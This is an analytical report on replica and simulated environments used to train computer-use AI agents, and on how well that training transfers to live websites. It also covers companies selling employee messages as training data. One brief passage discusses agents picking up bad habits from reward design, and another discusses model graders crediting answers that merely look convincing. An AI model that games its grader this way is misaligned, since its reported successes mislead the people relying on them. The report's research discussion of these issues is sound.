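Desktop programs keep much of their state in separate files and settings, so each task needs its own starting files and check. Wang and colleagues use two coding agents to write both. For a task such as adding a total to a sales spreadsheet, a Generator agent writes one script that creates the spreadsheet and another that produces a correctly finished version, and runs them on two virtual machines. A Discriminator agent then writes the grading program, which must distinguish the two versions. The Discriminator can see the task and both results, but not the Generator's scripts.

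Wang and colleagues separate the jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a grader that re-checks its own construction steps. In the spreadsheet example, the grader might require a total in cell E12 because the agent's script put one there, and fail an attempt that put the same total in E13. Separating the jobs does not rule this out, since the Discriminator can still see the total in E12. The team therefore adds a filter in which language models vote on each task's quality and a model attempts the task. The finished collection has 32,112 tasks across desktop and web applications.

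Programs that run on another company's servers are harder to supply in a container. Kourabi and Patel describe tools from the company HUD that package a program such as a browser, a game or Google Sheets in a container. A second layer translates the model's commands into actions in the program and returns the results. The container can hold an entire game, or the browser used to open Google Sheets, but the spreadsheets normally stay on Google's servers, so restarting the container does not reset them.

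WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, uses separate installations, or instances, of ServiceNow, a commercial system that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Each instance has its own records. Agents work with the product's real forms and permission rules, but developers need ServiceNow's cooperation to train agents there at scale.

Kourabi and Patel point out that Google's product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs and Sheets, while someone outside the company who builds a copy has to guess which functions matter most. Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow Google's use of this information.

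### Substitutes and clones

TheAgentCompany, another workplace benchmark, uses open-source programs in place of commercial ones, as WebArena uses Postmill in place of Reddit. The developer gets working server software, including whatever permission rules it has, and can inspect and restore its database. An agent trained on the open-source program still has to learn the commercial product's menus and rules.

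The choice between the three methods comes down to realism, licence and control:

| Method | Realism | Licence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the real program (OSWorld, WorkArena) | The product's own screens and rules | Simple for open-source programs, while commercial ones need the owner's permission | High on the developer's own machines, lower on the owner's servers |
| Use an open-source substitute (TheAgentCompany) | Real software, but with different screens and rules from the commercial product | Permits copying and changes | High, including the database |
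| Build a clone (Echoverse, sellers' copies of Slack, Salesforce and PowerPoint) | Limited to what the builder noticed and reproduced | No need to license the original program, but possible legal claims from its owner | Highest, since the builder can create any state or fault |

Microsoft built its clones with a system that expands a few example scenarios into a specification, and then into a list of claims that a program can test. For a calendar, one claim might be that cancelling a meeting removes it for every participant. The system generates the application, tests each claim on the running copy and repairs what fails. A copy with an unresolved serious fault does not go on to the next stage.

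The resulting applications have some of the structure that a shopping site lacks. In EchoCare, the health-records application, each change to an order adds an entry to an audit trail. EchoMail tracks a message from draft to delivery, reply and labels. For EchoStay, Microsoft could use real Airbnb listings from a public dataset, but it had no comparable source for mail, bank accounts or patient records, so it generated them under rules meant to keep them consistent. A bank balance that didn't match the transactions, for example, would make some tasks impossible to grade.

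A copy that passes every claim matches Microsoft's specification, which may differ from the software in a real hospital. Outsiders can't easily check for differences because Microsoft hasn't released code for the mail, banking and health-record clones. It has released code for EchoStay, EchoForge and two small applications for practising date pickers and filters.

Many business software suppliers, unlike most shops, publish client libraries, which are code that other programs use to communicate with the service. The software blogger Simon Willison quotes Jay Taylor, who created clones of business services for software testing and aimed for complete compatibility with the most popular of these libraries. Builders can then use a library written for the real service to test the clone. This doesn't test the visual interface, and the method Willison describes adds only a simplified one. That is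 enough for a program that sends requests directly, but an agent that works by looking and clicking also needs the real menus.

### Copying old software with its faults

Most builders would repair a form that keeps resetting itself. Amazon's AGI Lab includes such forms on purpose. Amazon Science's *How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can’t replace* (2026) explains that banks, insurers and state agencies often put a modern web page on top of an older portal, a still older database and a mainframe. The lab builds simulations of systems like these, for work such as airline booking and processing taxes and benefits. They reproduce several kinds of awkward behaviour:

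- A pop-up appears late because the system requires the steps in a certain order.
- A field refuses input until the user has saved a value somewhere else.
- A form resets because a job on the server restarted halfway through.
- The user has to enter the same information twice, once for the page and once for the program that processes it later.

Jason Laster, an engineer at the lab, wants its practice environments to have "all of the warts, all of the issues."

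Amazon Science says these behaviours are the system's real logic, not glitches. That fits the late pop-up, which enforces a rule, but it fits the resetting form less well, because a restarted job is an accident. The agent should reorder its steps to satisfy a rule, but after an accident it should check what the system saved before trying again.

In one of Amazon's exercises, the agent adds a pet to a flight reservation, but the system may silently drop the entry. The agent has to reopen the itinerary to check whether the pet was added. If it assumes the first try failed, it may add the pet twice, and if it assumes success, the passenger may arrive at the airport with a pet the airline doesn't expect.

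Deliberate faults are useful only if the builder can control them. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists five requirements for a practice environment: realism, enough working paths to explore, varied data, correct verifiers and stable infrastructure. Unplanned timeouts and unreliable resets make training less stable. A form that always resets after the third field gives every attempt in a group the same problem, but a server that crashes at random does not.

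The lab also warns that an agent trained in an overly simple environment learns only what to do when everything works. *From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026) describes an agent that can submit an expense in a sandbox but mishandles an expired session. The *REAL* sites open with the user already logged in, so they offer little practice with expired sessions.

Amazon's faults still leave the agent a way to finish the task. Zhang and colleagues found that faults such as missing submit buttons cause large losses in training, but a missing button can make a task impossible, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with Amazon's approach. It is still unclear how much Amazon's faults help. Amazon Science describes an agent that noticed it had entered only one dependant on a simulated benefits application, went back, corrected the omission and continued. However, Amazon Science gives no success rates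 and does not compare agents trained with and without the faults.

### Inventing a whole company

Some suppliers now also simulate the company that uses the software. In *AGI Advance* (2026), Turing, which supplies training data and environments, describes a sales environment with replicas of the interfaces of four business platforms. The environment's verifiers check individual steps of the agent's work.

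Turing also created Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer. Its staff have salaries and personal lives, according to WOWO, an American radio station that summarised a report in The Atlantic. Simulated workplaces like this contain financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and office gossip.

Because the messages include gossip, an agent that has to find out why an order is late must pick the two relevant messages out of many irrelevant ones, as an employee would. The records also have to be consistent, so if an email mentions a pay rise, the payroll should show it unless the discrepancy is part of the task.

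Suppliers hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to recreate the harder work. One simulated lawsuit concerns a death at an assisted-living facility and comes with more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. Software developers could probably copy the program that stores these files but would need a lawyer's help to decide which documents matter and what a good analysis looks like.

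The Atlantic's report also raises the concern that agents could pick up bad workplace habits from Cirrus Sleep, whose staff often burn out and rarely take time off. This probably depends on how the agents are graded. An agent that earns full reward for booking a meeting during somebody's holiday has a reason to do it again. If the exhausted employees only appear in the emails as background, the effect is harder to predict, and WOWO's summary mentions no test of it.

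### Filling the copies with real messages

Invented offices can lack the disorder of real ones. Ali Ansari runs micro1, which sells a mock holding company for agents to practise in. He says in Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that AI developers need the noise of real workplaces to test their models accurately. By contrast, Scale AI's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today* advertises environments "built with real enterprise data", in which agents carry out tasks inside a realistic company.

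Failed start-ups are one source of this material. In April 2026, SimpleClosure, which helps founders shut down their businesses, launched Asset Hub, a service that lets them license their Slack messages, emails, documents and source code to AI developers. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* cites a Forbes report that SimpleClosure arranged nearly 100 such deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack* reports that the former head of cielo24, a transcription company, said she received hundreds of thousands of dollars for 13 years of records.

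Companies that are still in business sell their records too. *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026) reports payouts from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a few million, though smaller companies rarely have enough data to qualify. In October 2026, micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion over 12 months buying and licensing company data, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*.

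To turn an archive into a practice environment, someone has to load the messages into working mail and chat programs, then write tasks and verifiers. Like a recorded website, an archive can't respond to anything new, because it contains only the replies people actually gave. If the agent asks the finance director a question nobody asked at the time, the builder needs a simulated director to answer it.

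In the largest known sale, Google agreed to pay $10 million for internal data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. The archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Google said it would use the data for product development and AI training. That could include filling a simulated airline office, but outsiders may learn little about how the data is eventually used.

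### The objection from privacy

Employees did not write these messages for sale, and Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that the data involves "identifiable people." Clubic explains that employees usually have little legal say because Slack's terms treat the employer as the customer who owns the workspace's data. In IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*, law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa calls it an "ethically gray area" whether consent to workplace data collection also covers a later sale.

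Sellers reply that they remove personal information first, as SimpleClosure says it does before licensing any data. Google said that a third party would rigorously scrub the Spirit records before Google received them. But ConsumerAffairs' *Why is Google buying defunct Spirit Airlines’ internal data?* points out that removing names may not be enough, because context can still identify a person. For example, if only one mechanic in Detroit took leave in March, a message about that leave identifies the mechanic even without a name.

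Ansari admits that anonymisation is not foolproof. Bobby Samuels, whose company Protege vets and sells data to AI developers, warned that badly anonymised data could expose individuals to the companies that receive it and leak into a model's output.

The risk is hard to remove because buyers want the links between records. Sunset, a competitor of SimpleClosure, values histories more highly when they connect well across platforms, according to Clubic. An agent practising Dana's refund needs to match her across the chat, the approval list and the audit history. A seller can replace her name with the same invented name everywhere, but anyone who recognises her in one record can then find her in the others.

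The flight attendants' union raised this problem in the Spirit case. My Big Plunge's *Google Is Buying Spirit Airlines’ Data for $10 Million to Train AI* reports that the sale agreement required the connections between datasets to stay intact, which the union said could let a buyer reconstruct information about individuals or small groups. Google later agreed to stricter de-identification, and the union said the sale would exclude employees' health and medical information. A bankruptcy judge approved the deal on 17 November 2026, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*.

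## Experiments that train in replicas and test on other sites

Nobody needs an agent that can only book flights on a copy of United's website. Developers want transfer, which is improvement on live sites or other unseen software that results from practice in replicas. Researchers use the word for four different tests, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose an agent has practised on FlyUnified, the copy of United's site:

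- New tasks on the same replica: the agent trained on one-way bookings there and now has to book a return trip.
- The original of the copied site: the agent books a ticket on United's real website.
- A live site it did not practise on: the agent books with Delta, and the training collection contained no copy of Delta's site.
- A different test suite: the agent works on simulated sites that another team built, such as WebArena's shop and forum.

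If an agent trains on a replica of United's site, success on new tasks in that replica shows only that it did not memorise particular bookings. A test on United's real site shows whether the replica was close enough to be useful, and a test on Delta's site shows whether the agent learned something about airline sites in general. Another team's test suite is convenient because nobody blocks the agent and a program can check the records, but those conditions also make it weaker evidence about the live web.

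### Practice in replicas compared with practice on live sites

*WebHarbor* compares RL in replicas with RL on live websites. Both runs started from OpenWebRL-4B-SFT, a model with about 4 billion parameters that had learned only by imitation, and used the same learning method, browser actions and GPT-4.1 reward. WebHarbor-4B was trained on 2,288 tasks in 123 replicas, while OpenWebRL-4B was trained on live websites.

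The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

| Test | Graded by | Shared starting model | After RL on live sites | After RL in replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | Model | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | Model | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena, agent already logged in | Program | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebArena, agent has to log in | Program | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
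| WebHarbor's own test set | Program | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The team kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training, so the first row shows results on live sites the agent had not trained on. WebHarbor-4B scored 7.1 points higher than the agent trained on the live web.

Online-Mind2Web mostly tests agents on the original versions of sites that the team copied. The team built replicas of 147 services from the benchmark and trained on 123 of them, but did not use the benchmark's own tasks. WebHarbor-4B led by 3.4 points on this benchmark.

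The agent's lead was about half as large on Online-Mind2Web, where it had practised on copies of most of the sites, as on the other benchmark. This suggests that it learned skills that work on many websites rather than mainly the layouts of particular ones, but the two benchmarks also have different tasks and judges. A more direct check would compare its Online-Mind2Web results on the 123 sites it trained on with those on the other 24, but the team does not report them separately.

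### Reasons for caution about the comparison

The team took the other models' live-site scores from the OpenWebRL paper rather than rerunning the models, so the websites may have changed between the two sets of tests. The two teams overlap, which makes a comparison unfair to OpenWebRL less likely but doesn't correct for changes to the websites.

The live scores also exclude attempts that ended at a CAPTCHA or a similar obstacle. About 38% of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were blocked, which would leave roughly 186. A lead of 3.4 points on 186 tasks is about six tasks, which could easily be chance. The exclusions also make every agent in the table look more successful than it would be in actual use. If blocked tasks counted as failures, WebHarbor-4B's score would fall from 70.4% to about 44%.

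Because each attempt runs into different obstacles, the agents' scores do not cover the same tasks. Only 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks were valid for all three agents compared. On the 128 of these that asked the agent to find information, WebHarbor-4B beat the shared starting model by 15.1 points, a large improvement but well below the 23.4-point difference between their full scores.

The agents also practised on different tasks. Many of WebHarbor's tasks require logging in or changing stored records, which an agent can rarely practise on a live site. WebHarbor-4B may have done better because of these tasks, so the result does not show that an agent would learn more from a copy of United's site than from the original if it practised the same tasks on both. A developer might not care about this distinction, since replicas make such tasks possible.

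Finally, the team had only enough computing power to train one model. A run with a different random seed might have produced a larger or smaller gap, and a much larger model might have gained less.

### Smaller gains when a program does the grading

In the bottom three rows of the table, a program checks the outcome, and WebHarbor-4B improves much less on its starting model.

The team tested WebHarbor-4B on 226 tasks from WebArena, a different test suite whose sites were not in the training data. It completed 65 of them, while the starting model completed 59. Most of the gain came from one site, the administration pages of the online shop, where the trained agent completed five more tasks than the starting model. On the shop itself, it completed two fewer.

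The improvement was larger when the agent had to log in with a name and password from the task description. In that setting, the starting model completed 48 tasks and WebHarbor-4B completed 59. The team attributes the larger improvement to the login practice in its replicas, which is plausible because most training on live sites includes none. But the scores for individual sites are too noisy to add much support. On the GitLab site, WebHarbor-4B completed 14 tasks when it was already logged in and 17 when it had to log in first. An extra step should not make a task easier, so a difference of three tasks on one site is probably due to chance.

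WebHarbor's own test set contains two tasks from each of its 153 sites. Of these 306 tasks, 246 are new tasks on replicas the agent had trained on, and 60 are on replicas it had never seen. The agent gained only 0.9 points when scored by the scripts, although one would expect this to be the easiest of the four kinds of transfer.

The choice of graders may explain part of the contrast with the live benchmarks. GPT-4.1 supplied the training reward and also graded the WebVoyager attempts, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, graded Online-Mind2Web. Answers that only look convincing could therefore score well on both benchmarks.

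The type of task probably matters too. The live benchmarks mostly involve looking something up, while many WebArena and WebHarbor tasks involve changing something. OpenWebRL-4B, which trained on live sites, gained 20 points on Online-Mind2Web but fell below its starting model in all three rows graded by a program. It also fell below its starting model on WebHarbor's tasks when a model was the judge, so the difference in graders cannot fully explain the results. Training on live sites seems to have made it better at finding information and worse at other tasks.

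That decline affects some of WebHarbor's most impressive figures. The team reports that WebHarbor-4B beat OpenWebRL-4B by 13.3 points on tasks in its own test set that require a login, and by 21.4 points on WebArena's transactions. Across WebHarbor's whole test set, WebHarbor-4B led by 10.3 points according to the scripts, but 9.4 of those points come from OpenWebRL-4B's fall below the starting model. The comparison is good evidence that RL in replicas avoided this decline, but much weaker evidence that the agent learned to log in and buy things from the replicas.

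### Other tests on live websites

Chae and colleagues used imitation instead of RL to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on websites recreated by a coding agent. Of 136 attempted sites, 39 did not work, and the researchers trained on the other 97. An agent attempted tasks on each site, a program checked the results, and the models learned from the successful attempts.

The researchers tested the models on 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks whose sites did not block agents. The number of tasks completed rose from 29 to 45 for Qwen3-4B and from 25 to 54 for Llama 3.2 3B. A model judged the attempts, as in WebHarbor's live tests.

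Chae and colleagues say they left out of training any site that overlapped with the test, so these results are for live sites the agent did not practise on. But their full collection contains copies of Apartments.com and Discogs, which are both on Online-Mind2Web's list. The result is a clean test of unfamiliar sites only if those copies were left out.

Chae and colleagues also compared their data with ADP, a pooled collection of recordings from earlier projects. Training on ADP lowered Qwen3-4B's score slightly, to 25 tasks, but raised Llama's to 53, one fewer than with data from the 97 recreated websites. They attribute ADP's good result with Llama to overlap between its recordings and the benchmark.

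Xie and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 5,856 successful trajectories from 74 of the sites that WebAnything copied. They tested it live on the easy portion of Odysseys, a benchmark of long tasks on real websites. Each task has a list of conditions, so an agent can get partial credit.

On the 44 tasks with valid results for both models, the original model met 41 of 208 conditions and the trained model met 54. The original model completed two tasks in full and the trained model completed four. Some Odysseys tasks start on Amazon, Apple, Google or YouTube, and the training sites included copies of all four. The results therefore combine sites the trained model had practised on as copies with sites it had not practised on at all, and the numbers are too small to separate the two.

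The same group compared three sources of training data by fine-tuning a separate model on each:

| Source of the data | Successful trajectories | Conditions met on 189 Odysseys tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WebAnything | 661 | 10.4% |
| WebHarbor | 617 | 6.9% |
| VeriEnv (Chae and colleagues) | 663 | 6.4% |

The VeriEnv trajectories were longer than WebAnything's and gave the model trained on them about two-thirds more examples, so a lack of data does not explain why it scored lowest. But those trajectories came from only five websites, while WebHarbor's came from 16. The researchers used WebHarbor's trajectories for imitation, although WebHarbor's developers had trained their own agent by RL. WebAnything's developers also wrote the training tasks for their own copies.

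Xie and colleagues do not report the untrained model's score on these 189 tasks, so their comparison ranks the three sources but does not show whether any of them improved the model.

### Test suites built by other teams

The remaining results come from different test suites. "Before" is the score of the original model, before any practice in the replicas.

| Training environments | Model | Test suite | Before | After |
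|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | REAL | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena-Verified | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| VeriEnv | Llama 3.2 3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
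| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |

*REAL* is a set of replicas, so the first row shows that training on one group's replicas improved performance on another group's. This result is not evidence about performance on the real Amazon or Airbnb sites.

The two groups copied some of the same companies' sites. WebAnything's training sites included a copy of Amazon, and *REAL* includes a different one, Omnizon. Xie and colleagues checked for overlap by comparing web addresses, but that would not reveal the shared source because Omnizon has its own address. They also looked for training instructions that closely matched the test tasks and found none.

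The trained model completed 31 of 91 *REAL* tasks, compared with 22 before training. It succeeded on 15 tasks that the original model had failed, and failed six that the original model had completed. If training made no difference and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Eleven other tasks failed for technical reasons during the trained model's test. Counting those as failures barely changes the improvement, with the success rate rising from 21.6% before training to 30.4% after.

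On WebArena-Verified, a checked version of WebArena, the effect depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a particular page | 22.2% | 40.7% |
| Change something on the site | 10.5% | 42.0% |
| Find and report information | 20.8% | 12.0% |

Much of the fall on information tasks may be due to formatting. The strict grader requires answers in JSON, a format with exact rules for brackets and quotation marks. When Xie and colleagues ignored the format, the trained model passed 105 of the 325 information tasks instead of 39. They did not regrade the original model this way, and its score might have risen too, so it is unclear whether the training made the agent better or worse at finding information.

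Format still matters when such an agent is used inside another program. A program that requires JSON can't use a correct fare if the agent returns it in a sentence.

### Larger models and desktop programs

Wang and colleagues tested the largest models and used RL to train them on 10,858 tasks from more than 80 of their environments. The gains on WebArena, whose sites were not among those environments, were modest, at 3.7 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger one.

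The gains on OSWorld-Verified were much bigger, but the replicas may not account for all of them. CUA-Gym also includes real desktop programs, and OSWorld tests desktop work. The smaller model improved most on spreadsheets, on tasks that use several programs, and in a code editor. Practice in actual office software is at least as likely to explain these gains as practice in a mock mail program.

Wang and colleagues' records help separate the effect of RL from that of imitation. After the imitation stage, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, below the original model's 54.5%. The improvement to 62.1% must therefore have come during RL, when the model learned from its own attempts. Because of the cost, they ran their largest experiments only once each, so they cannot say how much of the difference between the two models is due to chance.

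Across the WebArena rows, the models that started lowest generally gained most, though this is only a rough pattern because the editions of WebArena and the training methods differ. A plausible reason is that small models often fail by formatting actions incorrectly or losing track of the task, and they can learn to avoid these mistakes on almost any working website. A model that already completes half the tasks has fewer such mistakes to correct. Chae and colleagues attribute their gains partly to more consistent reasoning and actions.

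The leading AI companies pay the most for replicas, but none of these experiments trains one of their own models. The largest model tested gained only 2 points on WebArena. Leading models might gain more from harder tasks or more expensive replicas, but the published results do not show this.

### More websites or more practice on each

Chae and colleagues found that scores on both WebArena and Online-Mind2Web generally rose as they trained on more recreated websites. But each site comes with about 50 tasks, so adding sites also adds training tasks. The model might have improved just as much with more tasks on the sites it already had.

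Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained the smaller model by imitation on three selections of successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Environments | Trajectories per environment | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | About 3,000 |
| 80 | 38 | About 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | About 6,000 |

Training on the same number of trajectories from 80 environments instead of 10 modestly improved scores on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the number of trajectories from the 80 environments improved scores much more.

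Wang and colleagues conclude from this that variety brings gains that more trajectories alone could not. To show that, they would need a fourth selection with 6,000 trajectories from the original 10 environments. If it matched the best of the other three, variety would hardly matter. The experiment shows a small gain from variety and a considerable one from more trajectories.

The test may also understate the value of variety, because the researchers trained the model on mock web applications but tested it on desktop software. Practice on 80 websites instead of 10 might help an agent more on an unfamiliar website than in a spreadsheet program.

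Training on more tasks also helped in their RL runs, which gave the smaller model about 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks. The 12,000-task run scored highest and was still improving, with no clear sign of levelling off.

### The missing test on a real account

None of these papers trains an agent on a replica of a company's service and then tests it on the real service while logged in. This is the test that matters most to someone who buys a replica of Salesforce in order to sell an agent that works in Salesforce.

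No experiment has tested whether training in replicas makes agents better at changing records on live sites. The live benchmarks contain almost no tasks that need an account, and the evidence on bookings, messages and changed settings comes from other simulated sites, where the agent cannot lose anyone's money. The case for transfer to real purchases therefore assumes that an agent that gets better at finding information on live sites and at changing records in simulations will also get better at changing records on live sites.

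Chae and colleagues came closest to training an agent on replicas and testing it on the real sites. They treated WebArena's sites as stand-ins for real services, made copies of them, and let an agent practise only on the copies. It improved more than an agent trained by PAE, a method that uses the original sites and takes its rewards from a model judge, especially on the shop and its administration pages. The design implies that the researchers measured this on WebArena's own sites, though they do not say so outright. If they did, the experiment tested whether practice on a copy helps on the original. But the originals were open-source programs on the researchers' own computers, with no bot detection, redesigns or real customers.

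Chae and colleagues argue in the same paper that training in copies of websites should transfer better than training in robotics simulations, where small differences in physical properties such as friction or joint wear can ruin what a robot has learned. Websites don't have these physical properties, and a button either submits the form or does not. But the researchers add that the copy must faithfully reproduce how the site works, and some of their own copies did not because their search was faulty.

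A proper test would need two agents that start from the same model. One would practise on a copy of United's site, and the other would practise for the same number of attempts on copies of other airlines' sites. Both would then book refundable tickets through test accounts on United's real site, and the researchers would check the bookings in those accounts. The difference between the two agents' results would measure how much the copy of United's site helped beyond general practice at booking flights.

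Nobody could run this cheaply or on a large scale without the airline's permission. Researchers also have good reasons to avoid real accounts. Xie and colleagues prohibit payments, posts, deletions and changes to real accounts by default, and Chae and colleagues recommend explicit safety tests before any agent trained on their copies does real work.

Business software may be a better place to start. WorkArena already runs on separate installations of ServiceNow, where a mistaken request harms nobody. A developer could train an agent on a clone of ServiceNow, then test it in a logged-in session on the real product. The test wouldn't cover bot detection or payments, but it would show whether an agent that learned a copy's menus and permissions can use the real ones.

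## What makes practice in a replica carry over

A real website, such as United's, may behave a little differently from the copy an agent practised on. The calendar may open on a different month, or the seat map may load after the price. These differences rarely matter in a two-click task, but a booking can take twenty steps, and a difference at any of them can cause the agent to make a mistake.

### How small differences add up

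Suppose the same agent attempts the same H-step booking on the replica and on the live site, and makes the same choice whenever it has seen the same things. Suppose also that at each step, if everything has matched so far, the two sites respond differently with probability at most e.

While the responses match, the two attempts are identical. They can end differently only if the sites respond differently at least once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

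|success rate on the replica − success rate on the live site| ≤ H × e

With e = 1% and H = 20, the success rates can differ by up to 20 points, so an agent that completes 80% of bookings on the replica might complete only 60% on the live site. The chance that all 20 responses match is at least 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, which lowers the limit to about 18 points.

This limit is a worst case because it assumes that every difference turns a success into a failure. A different photograph usually doesn't affect the result, and an agent that notices an unexpected page can often recover. The limit also applies to the same agent in the replica and the original, so it does not predict how much an agent learns from practice.

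Differences are rarely spread evenly over a task. If nineteen responses always match but the date picker responds differently in 20% of attempts, the limit is still 20 points. Fixing the date picker would help more than improving every other page.

### Large gains in practice, small gains on live sites

In July 2026, Microsoft reported how well practice in its Echoverse applications carried over. It used twelve environments, which it calls worlds. Ten are full applications, such as the mail, banking and holiday-rental programs, and the other two give practice with a single control. Microsoft trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, by SFT on 21,009 of GPT-5.4's successful trajectories. The "before" scores below are for the same model trained on only enough examples to learn the format of the browser actions.

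| Test | Before | After | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoBank | 76.6% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| EchoMail | 64.2% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| EchoCalendar | 13.6% | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| EchoChat | 8.6% | 46.7% | 76.2% |
| Average of all 14 tests in the environments | 36.5% | 67.1% | 80.7% |
| WebVoyager (live) | 66.5% | 71.5% | Not reported |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 40.5% | 43.4% | Not reported |

The small model had practised on the applications or types of control used in 12 of the 14 tests. On those 12, it came close to its much larger teacher and sometimes beat it. Training eliminated 48% of its failures in the environments, but only 15% of those on WebVoyager and 5% on Online-Mind2Web.

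Microsoft attributes the small live gains to coverage. The live benchmarks mostly test finding information on public sites, while the environments mostly train agents to change records behind a login. WebHarbor's result fits this explanation. Its agent practised on copies of public sites and gained 21 points on WebVoyager, although its use of RL may also have contributed.

The size of the benchmarks limits what the live scores can show. On the full sets, the gains would be about 32 of 643 tasks on WebVoyager and nine of 300 on Online-Mind2Web. If training had made no difference, two independent tests would show gaps at least this large about 5% of the time on WebVoyager and nearly half the time on Online-Mind2Web. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.

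Kar and colleagues also report that an agent can solve up to 51% of WebVoyager's tasks through search shortcuts, so part of the gain on WebVoyager may come from better searching rather than better handling of websites.

### Two more tasks on GitHub

As evidence that coverage matters, Microsoft reports that the score on WebVoyager's GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4% after it added EchoForge, its code-hosting application, to an earlier, smaller training mix.

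Microsoft does not state the number of GitHub tasks, but it is apparently 41 if each score comes from a single run. No other total up to 52 can produce a score that rounds to 58.5%, and 41 also fits the second score. The agent apparently went from 24 successes to 26. Two equally good agents would differ by at least two successes more than half the time.

The overall live scores also rose, from 50.9% to 52.9% on WebVoyager and from 29.5% to 31.1% on Online-Mind2Web. But both starting scores match those of the model before training, run without the hosted browser. Either the earlier mix had not improved either score, or the comparison starts from the untrained model and does not isolate the effect of EchoForge.

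Coverage may well matter. Two extra tasks on one site are too few to establish it.

### Deep and shallow environments

Microsoft calls an environment deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks require entirely through the interface, and if each workflow leaves a change in the records that a program can check. A replica of a bank's site can be deep even if it lacks features that no task needs, while a booking site with many pages is still shallow if the agent cannot set the number of guests.

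To test whether depth matters, the researchers trained two versions of the model for two live sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face (where developers share AI models). One version practised on short, self-contained tasks, and the other on tasks in which an early action changes the options available later.

| Live site | Before training | After shallow practice | After deep practice |
|---|---|---|---|
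| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

Microsoft lists among its contributions the finding that training in shallow worlds is "worse than not training at all". The evidence is the five-point fall on Allrecipes. The three Allrecipes scores are consistent with 32, 30 and 34 successes on 40 tasks, so the fall is probably a difference of two tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least two tasks more than half the time.

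The improvement on Hugging Face is larger, from 48.0% to 65.0%. Microsoft gives a total of 37 tasks, so the 17-point difference is about six tasks. Neither score matches a whole number of successes out of 37, which suggests that the scores are rounded or averaged. Two independent tests would differ this much by chance about 15% of the time. Across both sites, deep practice produced roughly 58 successes out of 77 and shallow practice 48, a difference that would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

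The number of Hugging Face attempts that ran out of steps fell from 15 to 9, which is some evidence that deep practice taught the agent to stop repeating actions that do nothing.

Still, the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of depth. Microsoft's blog post says that both models had the same exposure to the two sites, "so only depth differs", but Microsoft's technical report says that the two sets of trajectories were comparable in size but not matched one for one. The tasks also differed. Microsoft's definition would count an application as deep if every short task in it worked, so the result may be due more to practising long, connected tasks than to the quality of the software.

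Zhang and colleagues ran larger tests on a related question: whether repairing broken practice sites helps an agent elsewhere. They trained their small agent on generated sites before and after repair, then tested it on 180 WebArena tasks, 500 WebShop tasks and 560 tasks from MiniWoB++, an extended version of MiniWoB.

| Practice sites | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
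| Repaired, reward for completion only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, with rewards for partial progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The last row also changes the reward, so the middle row better shows what the repairs contributed. They added only about four successes on WebArena, but about 38 on WebShop and 54 on MiniWoB++, which are gains too large to dismiss as chance. Zhang and colleagues note that WebShop and MiniWoB++ look more like their practice sites than WebArena does. None of the three is a live website, but the results support the view that a practice site needs tasks an agent can finish.

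### Recordings against invented sites

Recorded sites contain the original pages, so they would make excellent practice sites if looking like the real web were enough. Kar and colleagues trained one agent on recorded sites and another on invented ones, then tested both on three live benchmarks.

| Practice sites | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6% | 21.8% | 24.1% |
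| Recorded real sites | 35.3% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Invented sites | 39.2% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

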